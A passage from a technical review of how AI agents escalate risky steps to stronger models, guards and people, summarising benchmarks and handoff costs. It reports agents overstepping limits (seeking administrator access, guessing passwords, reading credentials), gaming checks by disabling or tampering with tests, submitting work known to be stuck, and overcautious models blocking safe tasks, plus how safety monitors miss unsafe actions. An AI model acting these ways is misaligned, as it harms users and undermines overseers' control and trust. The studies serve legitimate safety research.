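| Approver and evidence | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
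|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker model, dialogue only | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model, dialogue and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

When GPT-5.6 Luna saw only the dialogue, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the matched safe cases. Asking it to predict the command's effects reduced harm further, but not false alarms. When it saw the command's actual effects, it could usually tell harmful cases from safe ones.

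The weaker model also blocked far fewer safe twins once it had this evidence, but it still allowed harm in a third of the dangerous tasks. The stronger model therefore made better use of the same report. But if two cases look identical to the classifier, a stronger model cannot separate them unless escalation adds new evidence.

A trial run is practical for changes to files, which the system can restore, but not for emails or payments, whose effects leave the sandbox. Caper therefore disables outside network access during the trial. On a broader set of coding tasks, adding the observed effects raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019.

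*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that check agents operating a desktop computer. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Each model saw the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. Gemini 3 Pro Preview labelled 79.9% correctly, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%.

Gemini correctly classified all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks where the researchers had altered the computer's state to make a shortcut dangerous. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history the agent should keep. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

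Adding Gemini as a guard made little difference to the outcomes of complete tasks. Without it, an agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guard stopped the other two. Of those two, the agent had completed one safely and one unsafely without the guard. The guard also turned one unsafe run into a safe one.

The benchmark also makes flags look more reliable than they would be in normal use, because 40% of its actions are unsafe. When Gemini flagged an action as unsafe, it was right 84% of the time. That precision and its F1 score imply that it caught about 70% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flagged about 9% of the safe ones. At those rates, if five of 1,000 steps were unsafe, only about 4% of its flags would be right.

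### Whether larger models judge better

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of model sizes. It uses two test sets from *ToolSafe* (2026), in which models judge individual tool calls before they run. The paper tests general-purpose models and its own small model trained for this task. The table gives accuracy and *F1*, which combines the share of unsafe calls a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

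| Model | Parameters | Dojo accuracy | Dojo F1 | Harm accuracy | Harm F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 86.6% | 72.6 | 72.1% | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 83.0% | 67.3 | 73.1% | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 94.6% | 91.3 | 71.3% | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | 93.9% | 90.3 | 68.8% | 76.4 |
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 95.7% | 93.0 | 73.8% | 75.2 |

On the Dojo set, the larger general models were clearly better than the small ones. On the Harm set, they had higher F1 but slightly lower accuracy, probably because they flagged more calls, both unsafe and safe. A larger model is therefore not always a better judge, and escalating a gate's verdicts to one may block more calls without making the verdicts more accurate.

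Training mattered as much as size. StepGuard, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of models many times larger. Zheng and colleagues trained it on generated runs that shared a history and then split into a dangerous action and safe alternatives. They also included harmless uses of the same tools so that StepGuard could not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. A model this small could plausibly check every step of an agent's run.

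Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. DeAction, a guard, has a reported accuracy of 84% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark built alongside it. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested it with the same model on their own benchmark, its accuracy was 58% and it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions.

Accuracy and F1 also ignore how serious each missed action was. *WebGuard* (2025) collects labels better suited to an escalation gate. Its annotators sorted actions from 193 websites into three tiers by their potential consequences. For example, typing a review without submitting it counted as safe.

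### Thinking before acting

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without thinking on dangers that can't be recognised from any single page. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for a client named Mei. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another says that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Confirming the booking is harmful only because both facts are true. A harmless version of the task lowers the temperature to 32 °C.

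Models flagged the danger when the researchers showed them the relevant pages and asked whether to go ahead. With thinking and all the pages, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reliably separated the harmful cases from their harmless counterparts, scoring 0.88 to 0.92 on a scale where 0 means no separation. It averaged 0 when it had only the page about the person or only the page about the item.

The models did much worse when they had to carry out the task themselves. The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, each ending in an irreversible confirmation. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models completed the harmful action in 71–92% of runs without thinking, and still did so in 18–52% with thinking. They completed at least 92% of the harmless twins in both modes, so the lower rate with thinking does not come from a general reluctance to act.

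The agents had opened the decisive page in at least 99% of runs, so missing information was not the main cause. With thinking enabled, they often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. One version of DeepSeek did this in 81–87% of its harmful runs. This favours a separate check just before an irreversible action, even if the same model does the checking. That check needs the relevant pages, but auto mode's classifier would not receive them because Anthropic removes tool results.

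The most cautious models were often less useful. The Claude and GPT models tested completed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations finished only 24–66% of the matching harmless tasks. More reasoning did not always help. At low effort, GPT-6.1-sol completed 84% of the harmless tasks. At high effort, it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks without reaching a decision.

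The source of a warning also affected whether the agents acted on it. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the danger, the general-purpose models completed the harmful action in 1–22% of runs. The same sentence in the colleague's email stopped them far less often. A gate that detects a danger may need to pass its warning to the agent as an instruction, because the agent may ignore a warning that appears only as text on the screen.

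## Letting the fast model ask for help

A separate classifier may lack the facts that make an action dangerous. The fast model has already read the whole history, so some designs drop the classifier and let the fast model decide when to call the strong one. But a model that has misread a task may also misjudge whether it needs help.

### A progress report at every step

In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the small model adds a short report to every step, explaining whether the latest steps have brought the task closer to its goal and ending in TRUE or FALSE. The small model continues after TRUE, but after FALSE the large model takes over for a limited number of steps. The small model resumes when that limit is reached or the task starts progressing again. The large model also runs the first few steps of every task to set the overall plan.

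Takeovers can get longer with repeated FALSE reports. The large model's step limit is min(B_max, B₀ + kl), where l is the number of FALSE reports in a row and B_max is a cap. Gao and colleagues set both B₀ and k to 2, so the first FALSE report gives the large model up to four steps and a second in a row gives it up to six.

They tested the method in two existing agent systems, DDV2 (with models of 7 and 38 billion parameters) and WebSailor (up to 32 billion). The tasks were 289 web-research questions in Chinese and 866 hard mathematics questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then speed relative to the large model alone.

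| Task and system | Small model alone | Random switching | AgentCollab | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, DDV2 | 18.3% / 1.54× | 22.3% / 1.12× | 33.9% / 1.36× | 34.6% / 1× |
| Mathematics, DDV2 | 8.0% / 3.38× | 9.2% / 1.33× | 21.1% / 2.31× | 23.3% / 1× |
| Web research, WebSailor | 14.2% / 2.03× | 14.9% / 1.20× | 22.5% / 1.50× | 25.5% / 1× |
| Mathematics, WebSailor | 11.3% / 2.48× | 9.2% / 1.03× | 13.3% / 1.29× | 14.0% / 1× |

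With DDV2, AgentCollab came within about two points of the large model while taking roughly a quarter less time on web research and less than half as long on mathematics. On 1,000 writing tasks, it scored 5.0, compared with 5.1 for the large model and 4.4 for the small one. The savings in money could differ from the savings in time.

The random baseline is a weak test of the progress reports. It chose between the two models with equal probability at every step, so it did not necessarily use the large model as often as AgentCollab did, and it was not guaranteed to start with the large model. TRIM, the trained step-level policy, is a better comparison. It reached 29.6% on web research with DDV2 at 1.18 times the large model's speed. TRIM scored slightly higher than AgentCollab in one case, reaching 13.6% on mathematics with WebSailor, but it ran more slowly.

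Gao and colleagues also varied parts of the design on the web-research questions:

- **Length of takeover.** With a fixed limit instead of a growing one, DDV2's accuracy fell from 33.9% to 32.5%, a difference of about four questions.
- **Frequency of reports.** With a report only every five steps, accuracy fell to 31.8% in DDV2 and from 22.5% to 19.4% in WebSailor. The agents ran only slightly faster, because the small model spent longer on dead ends.
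- **Fixed roles.** DDV2 has a planner and an executor that searches and reads. Using the large model only as the planner gave 24.6%, and using it only as the executor gave 27.3%. Both are well below AgentCollab, so its advantage probably does not come just from having the large model plan.

### Progress in the wrong direction

A self-assessing model can report progress when there is none. Gao and colleagues put this error rate at about 3% in DDV2 and 7% in WebSailor. If these are shares of all reports, the share of stalls missed could be higher. For example, an agent that is stuck at 10% of its steps would miss 30% of its stalls at a 3% error rate.

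Most of these errors did little harm on the benchmarks. Gao and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that the model corrected at least 95% within one more step and nearly all within two. But if an error leads to an irreversible action, correcting it one step later is too late.

The report also measures progress, and an agent can progress steadily towards the wrong result. If the fast model has picked the supplier call instead of the budget review, each later step still brings the task closer to completion, so an honest report would be TRUE until the wrong people get a notice. AgentCollab can detect some failures, but it has no trigger for an easy step with serious consequences.

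*Sibyl* (2026) trains the small model to ask for help instead of prompting it for reports. The small model can choose "call cloud" instead of an ordinary action, and the large model then supplies the action for that step. Training balances task success against the cost of the calls. This could in principle teach the model to ask for help before making serious mistakes, but only if the measure of success penalises them more heavily than minor ones.

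### Anthropic's advisor tool

When a fast model calls Anthropic's advisor tool, Anthropic's servers send the stronger model the full transcript, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, earlier results and whatever the fast model has written in the current turn. The fast model does not write a question or make regular reports. The stronger model has no tools, and only its final advice goes back to the fast model.

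According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the advice can be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The advisor never acts or writes to the user, so a stop signal works only if the fast model follows it. Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, says the fast model generally follows advice but departs from it when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim.

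A developer using the API can limit advisor calls per turn, but there is no limit by default. When the fast model reaches the limit, or when the advisor is overloaded or times out, the fast model receives an error message and continues without advice. This suits a tool meant to improve average performance, but before an irreversible action it would be safer to wait for the advisor's answer.

Claude Code has no setting to cap or force calls, although users can ask for a call in their instructions. The API can force a call on a given request, but several of the newest fast-model options, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls.

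The advisor must be at least as capable as the model it advises. For example, Sonnet can consult Opus or Fable, and a model can consult another copy of itself. The Claude Code guide recommends pairing Opus with Opus for "high-stakes tasks", where an independent check matters more than cost. A person chooses this pairing for the whole task, and the choice does not affect which steps trigger a call.

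### What triggers a call

The tool's built-in description encourages the fast model to call near the start of a complex task and when it runs into difficulty. Anthropic found that models tend to call too rarely on coding tasks, and offers a longer prompt for them. The prompt tells the fast model to look around first and then consult the advisor at these points:

- before it starts writing or commits to an interpretation
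- when errors recur or the approach isn't working
- when it is considering a different approach
- when it thinks the task is complete, after saving the result.

These triggers depend on the stage of the work or on being stuck. None asks how much damage the next action could do.

An optional rule in the prompt for Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model line, comes closer. It requires an advisor call before the agent's first file edit or other command that changes something. In the prompt's words, the call is "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment." It is required even for one-line edits, but not for reading files. The rule therefore separates actions by their effects, much as STEPGATE's lowest tier does, and it applies even when the model is confident.

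However, the rule covers only the first change in a task. An agent that consults the advisor before correcting a spelling mistake can later delete a database without another call. The prompt also recommends a call for "risk questions", but only when the agent is giving analysis or a recommendation without touching a file. A rule based on consequences would require a new call before every destructive or external action.

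Anthropic measured how these prompts affected task success, not harm. A close variant of the Haiku prompt raised pass rates on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about four points on a web-browsing benchmark of 1,266 problems. With Opus as the working model, a similar rule improved results by 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had asked for help too rarely, but had almost no effect across a mixed set of tasks.

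Reminders had equally mixed effects. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 before its second turn that it had not yet consulted the advisor raised pass rates by about seven points. The same reminder made no measurable difference for Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. A reminder can also prompt the call too early. On tasks where the model normally made its first call at turn seven or later, results were three to four points lower with a reminder at turn two, probably because the advisor had too little to read.

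### What the advisor adds

In Anthropic's launch tests, published in April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on a multilingual software-repair benchmark and cost 11.9% less per task. But the advised version also used the recommended prompt and had thinking switched off, while Sonnet alone had it switched on, so some of the saving could come from Sonnet not generating thinking tokens.

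Haiku 4.5 gained much more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. The pair cost 85% less per task than Sonnet alone but scored 29% lower in relative terms.

According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, a newer pairing of Sonnet 5 with the more expensive Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable's score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. Sonnet asked Fable for advice about once per task. Access to a stronger model is clearly useful, but none of these tests compares calls made when the fast model chooses with the same number of calls made at random moments.

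*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with other models. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it up to four times per task. In one condition, the language model coordinating the agent decided when to ask for advice. In another, software triggered the requests at points based on Anthropic's recommendations: near the start, near the end and after a stall.

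The paper's own system, ARIA, uses a small table that lists combinations of three things: the stage of the task, whether the last output contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. For each combination, ARIA has learned from the final outcomes of past runs whether a call is worth its price.

The table below gives success rates averaged over three runs of each test set. The test sets had 50, 50 and 40 tasks. The call counts are for software repair only.

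| Who decides when to ask | Calls per task | Software repair | Terminal work | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fast model alone) | 0 | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Coordinating model | 0.41 | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Random choice | 2.53 | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Anthropic-style triggers | 2.75 | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Nobody (strong model alone) | – | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

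The coordinating model called the stronger model only 0.41 to 0.61 times per task, and 64% to 77% of those calls came in the last third of the run. Yet it did about as well as a setup that made several times as many calls at random moments. The few moments it chose therefore seem to have been good ones, and its main fault was calling too rarely and too late. Claude models learn about the advisor tool from its description and may use it more readily than this coordinator did.

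Timing made the largest difference on software repair, where ARIA beat random consultation by 20 points with a similar number of calls. On terminal work, the gap was four points, which could be chance with 50 tasks. Consulting at every opportunity until the four calls ran out scored only 34.0% on software repair. More than half of ARIA's calls on software repair came just before the agent submitted its work.

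A fast model that asks for help at the right time may still not act on the answer. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repair, the main problem was that the agent received relevant advice and ignored it. A language model classified these failures, and people checked a sample. A strong model that reviews a risky step would need the power to block it, which an advisor lacks.

### Each model has its own threshold

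A fast model that decides when to ask for help applies some threshold, even if nobody set one. *Act or Escalate?* measures that threshold in eight models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used four datasets of real human decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

Each test has two turns. In the first, the model reads a case and makes a prediction. It also gets a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy, such as a rule that is right for 91% of applicants with high credit scores. In the second turn, the model sees its prediction and chooses whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

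DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju repeated this with hints of different accuracy and plotted how often a model escalates at each level. They then fitted a straight line to find the model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
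| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates more than half its cases even when its information is perfect. The optimal threshold depends on costs, which these prompts did not give, so no single figure in the table is wrong. But the thresholds imply very different costs. GPT-5-mini's would be right if an error cost about twice as much as a person's time, and Llama 4 Maverick's if it cost about 12 times as much. Model size does not predict the threshold, which is higher for the larger Qwen model but lower for the larger GPT model.

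A developer who replaces one fast model with another could therefore change the escalation rate drastically without touching the prompt.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing its new escalation rate with the earlier curve. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and it also escalated 30% when the hint was 85% accurate, its implied estimate is 85%. This estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%).

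Averages can hide errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A threshold tuned on one type of task could fail badly on the other.

### Stating the stakes without time to think

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad an error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which means the model should act only when it is more than 75% confident. They also tried letting the model think longer. The table shows the share of escalation decisions that were correct.

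| Prompt and mode | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost sentence only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change did much alone, but together they added almost 17 points. Thinking by itself made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made Qwen act more often when it should have escalated. GPT-5-mini improved with the cost sentence alone, possibly because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning. The thinking runs used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

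This matters for agents whose fast model is a non-thinking mode. Telling such a model in the system prompt that a wrong payment costs $500 may not make it escalate more payments. The developer could turn on thinking for the escalation decision alone, but that adds tokens to every step, including harmless searches. To use fewer tokens, the developer could leave the stakes out of the prompt and have software calculate the expected loss. The software can take a failure probability from the model's token probabilities, look up the loss for that type of action and multiply the two.

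Training can also teach a model to use the costs when deciding whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made at least 98% of decisions correctly in every test, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

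Without the hint, its accuracy fell to about 84% on the two collections tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but invented the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A wrong figure seldom changed the decision when the cost ratio was extreme, but at a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. An agent at work usually has no hint, so the training solved the arithmetic, which a line of code could already handle, but not how to estimate the chance of failure.

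### Noticing that something is missing

In those tests, every case ended with an explicit question about whether to escalate. But an agent in the middle of a task first has to notice that there is something to ask. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries.

Each task began as a complete specification and was then given three to five gaps. Some gaps remove a necessary value, such as how short a racing pit stop must be to count as "quick". Others make a requirement ambiguous or contradict it elsewhere. The agent has a tool for asking a person, played by a language model that reveals the missing fact only if the question is about one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the facts and then when it had to ask for them.

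| Model | Database queries: all facts / must ask | Gaps resolved | Software: all facts / must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% / 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% / 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% / 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% / 9.4% | 34.6% |

Trinh and colleagues report an overall fall from 75–89% to 4–24% across both types of task. The fall is steep partly because of the scoring, since a single unresolved gap makes a task impossible. An agent that had a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, would resolve all four only 13% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a better measure of judgment, and on the software tasks it never exceeded 37%.

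The GPT models mostly failed by working from confident but wrong assumptions, and they seldom asked. Claude more often recognised a problem but did not act on it. In 45% of its failures to stay aligned with the request, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. A gate that checked this reasoning could have caught those cases.

Many gaps become visible only after work begins. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

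Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. On 30 unseen tasks of each type, it asked more relevant questions, missed fewer gaps and solved more tasks. What it learned from database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. But the reward gave every gap equal weight, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do.

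### Continuing after the evidence says stop

Some agents collect all the evidence they need and still do not ask for help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the computer environment of 102 solvable software-repair tasks. In one case, the agent has to fix a file that only an administrator can change. Gemini 3.5 Flash had learned this by its fifth step, after its edit was refused, it saw who owned the file, and its attempt to change the file's permissions was refused. It then tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and carried on until it ran out of steps.

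The study covers eight models and 19,371 runs, each with a limit of 80 steps. For every fault, Chen and colleagues defined in advance which observations would show that the agent needed outside help. When the fault was permanent, agents made those observations in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps.

Adding a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. The agents could already end a task and declare the result unverified, so the improvement came from giving them the option to request help and explaining it. The effect varied widely by model. Kimi K2.5 ran out of steps 73 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-Coder-30B requested help in only 19.7% of these runs.

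Persistence also led to dangerous actions. Agents guessed passwords, tried to read protected credentials or tampered with tests, and every such attempt that the study detected came after the evidence was complete. The escalation tool reduced the share of runs with such an attempt from 3.9% to 0.7%. In these tasks, a trigger that fires when the agent is stuck would also have prevented consequential mistakes, because the agents became reckless after their legitimate options ran out. It would not stop a confident agent from sending a notice to the wrong attendees.

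Easier escalation also led models to give up early in ten runs where the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two retries. They failed tasks they could probably have completed. Nine of the ten runs came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, which ignored the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the model. The monitor uses a few fixed rules to detect certain sequences of errors in the log, drawing on the same information available to the model. It then reminds the agent to review what it can still do and offers a partly completed request for help. On 102 new tasks with permanent faults, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. Escalating now triggered a repair of the environment, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without faults barely changed.

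### Asking a person and asking a stronger model

The helper in these three studies is a person, who can supply information or access that a stronger model cannot. Only the user knows which pit stops count as quick, and only an administrator can unlock the file. On such steps q is close to zero, so the improvements from asking a person do not carry over to asking a stronger model. The optimal threshold in *Act or Escalate?* also assumes a helper who is always right.

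Asking a stronger model also differs from asking a user because it interrupts nobody. Developers may train models to avoid bothering users, so a fast model might ask a stronger model more freely than it would ask a user. The direct evidence gives this only limited support. The coordinator in Sowietzki and colleagues' tests asked less than once per task, and Anthropic needed special prompts to get enough calls on coding work.

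Failures that occur before the model asks for help are more likely to carry over. A model that doesn't notice a missing fact, or notices and continues anyway, will not ask for help no matter who is available. Neither will a model that doesn't use information about the stakes unless it has time to think. Only *Act or Escalate?* varied how serious an error would be, and it stated this in the prompt. None of the three studies therefore tests whether a fast model can work out for itself that a step is consequential.

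A stronger model may also fail to recognize that the agent should ask the user. HiL-Bench tested frontier models from early 2026, the kind an agent would escalate to, and on the software tasks they left almost two thirds or more of the gaps unresolved.

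## What the stronger model receives at the handoff

Whatever triggers an escalation, the surrounding software then has to choose what the strong model will read. This choice affects the price of the *handoff*, the transfer of information and control from one model to another. It also affects how many of the fast model's mistakes the strong model inherits. The software can send:

- the full trajectory, with every message, tool call and result
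- a summary of the trajectory, written by either model
- a structured packet with a fixed set of fields
- the original request and the current state of the work, such as the edited files, with no account of how the fast model got there
- the original request alone, after undoing the fast model's work.

Anthropic's advisor tool sends the full transcript, for example, while STEPGATE sends a packet.

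### STEPGATE's packet

Younesi gives the packet six fields. The right-hand column shows how software might fill them in the calendar task.

| Field | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Current subgoal | Work out which meeting the user means |
| Names and formats of the relevant tools | Read an event, move an event |
| Short summary of the state | The search found two events this afternoon |
| The fast model's proposed call | Open the supplier call |
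| Uncertainty and risk data | High failure probability, tier R0 |
| Tool results needed for this decision | The two calendar entries |

The packet is meant to limit how much private data leaves the user's device. Younesi also recommends removing sensitive values the strong model does not need.

Leaving out context could make the strong model less accurate. The paper treats full context as an upper bound on accuracy and mentions evaluating it, but reports no accuracy comparison. Every routing method in its tests used the same packet, so the effect of the missing context is unknown.

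The packet also saved little text in the single-call test. The strong model processed 475 tokens per task when it handled every task. Under STEPGATE, which escalated 30.8% of tasks, it processed an average of 134.5 tokens across all tasks, or about 437 per escalated task. Nearly all the saving therefore came from escalating fewer tasks. Single-call tasks have little history to leave out, and a packet could save much more on a long run.

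### Passing coding work up

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of handoff on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by tests. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model received the full trajectory, a summary written by the first model, a summary it wrote itself, or no trajectory. It always received the original task and kept the first model's file edits.

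The switch came at the 5th, 10th, 15th, 25th, 35th, 45th or 50th percentile of the first model's normal run lengths, calculated separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. On medium tasks, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Luna after 8 to 11. Seven switch points, four interfaces and two directions gave 56 conditions per model family. Each model also worked alone, which brought the total to 58 conditions per family and 58,000 runs overall.

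Two measures place each result between the fast model and the strong one. R is the share of tasks solved, and C is the average cost per task:

Quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_fast) / (R_strong − R_fast)

Savings retention = 100 × (C_strong − C) / (C_strong − C_fast)

Quality recovery is 0 if the handoff solves no more tasks than the fast model alone, and 100 if it solves as many as the strong model alone. Savings retention is 100 if the handoff costs as much as the fast model alone, 0 if it costs as much as the strong model alone, and negative if it costs more than that.

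The table shows averages over the seven switch points. Each comparison includes only tasks where the first model was still working at the switch under all four interfaces.

| What the strong model receives | Claude: solved | Cost | Quality recovery | GPT: solved | Cost | Quality recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 0% | 58.7% | $0.06 | 0% |
| Full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 47% | 67.5% | $0.36 | 36% |
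| Summary by the fast model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 60% | 68.8% | $0.27 | 40% |
| Summary by the strong model | 69.6% | $0.98 | 49% | 68.8% | $0.43 | 40% |
| Edits without the trajectory | 72.4% | $0.81 | 64% | 79.7% | $0.50 | 84% |
| Original task only (restart) | 79.2% | $0.90 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 100% |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 100% | 83.7% | $0.47 | 100% |

With the full trajectory, the strong model recovered less than half of the quality gap in both families. For Claude, this handoff also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start, a savings retention of −285%. Letting Haiku finish its attempt and then running Opus from scratch would have cost $1.12, less than the $1.61 for having Opus continue from Haiku's trajectory.

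Continuing from the full trajectory is expensive because the stronger model has to reread a longer history at each step. Opus took about as many steps with the full trajectory as with Haiku's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much. For GPT, each step cost 1.6 times as much. Luna's runs are much shorter than Haiku's, and Sol costs about eight times as much per task as Luna, so continuing from the full trajectory was still cheaper than using Sol throughout.

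Removing the fast model's trajectory but keeping its edits raised the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). This suggests that the fast model's record of its own work misleads the strong model. When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so the problem is not simply that Opus mistakes Haiku's work for its own.

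When the stronger model received the full trajectory, later handoffs recovered less quality. Recovery fell from 57% at the three earliest switch points to 39% at the four latest for Claude, and from 44% to 30% for GPT. A gate that escalates only after repeated errors may therefore hand off when the stronger model can help less.

### Restarting instead of continuing

A restart solved more tasks than any of the four interfaces. Compared with keeping only the edits, it solved 6.8 percentage points more tasks with Claude, for nine cents more per task, and 4.0 points more with GPT, for one cent more. The fast model's edits may therefore mislead the strong model too. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart results by adding the cost of the fast model's discarded steps to runs by the strong model alone; they did not run restarts separately. The success rate for restarts is therefore the same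 as the strong model's alone because of how it was calculated.

In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works on a software issue for up to four turns. A trained 7-billion-parameter model then reads this partial trajectory and predicts whether the cheap model will succeed. If the predicted chance of success is too low, the strong model starts again from the original issue. Son and colleagues say that a strong model tends to repeat mistakes in reasoning it inherits, but they give no data for this and do not compare restarting with continuing. The Handoff Tax results support their choice to restart.

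Restarting so early wastes little money. In Son and colleagues' data, a complete run cost about three cents with GPT-5-mini and about 78 cents with Gemini 3 Pro. But predicting failure this early is difficult. On 100 held-out tasks, the predictor's AUROC was about 0.6 with both cheap models tested, no better than when it read only the issue. Reading the first turns still gave a better trade-off between cost and tasks solved on those 100 tasks, but a worse one on a second test set with GPT-5-mini.

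Restarting also works only if the software can undo the fast model's work, as a coding agent can by resetting files. If the fast model has already sent the calendar notice, a strong model that starts from the original request could send a second one unless its context includes a record of the first.

### Passing work down

Ganz and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the strong model started the task and the fast model finished it. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, then the cost per task.

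| What the fast model receives | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 54.6% / $0.41 | 63.6% / $0.05 |
| Full trajectory | 65.6% / $0.51 | 81.0% / $0.41 |
| Summary by the strong model | 66.8% / $0.52 | 79.8% / $0.43 |
| Summary by the fast model | 63.7% / $0.53 | 80.4% / $0.42 |
| Edits without the trajectory | 60.9% / $0.59 | 75.4% / $0.43 |
| Strong model alone | 75.8% / $0.85 | 85.8% / $0.47 |

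Here, keeping only the edits gave the worst results. The strong model's trajectory probably contains a diagnosis and a plan that the fast model could not have produced. Without it, the fast model had to work out more for itself. With only the edits, it took 1.6 times as many steps for Claude, and twice as many for GPT, as it did with the strong model's summary.

When the strong model takes over only briefly, as in AgentCollab, the fast model later resumes, so what each model receives from the other matters. The results favour trimming the fast model's history when handing off to the strong model, and keeping the strong model's reasoning when handing back. But this study did not test the two together, because every run had only one handoff.

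### Taking over from a similar model

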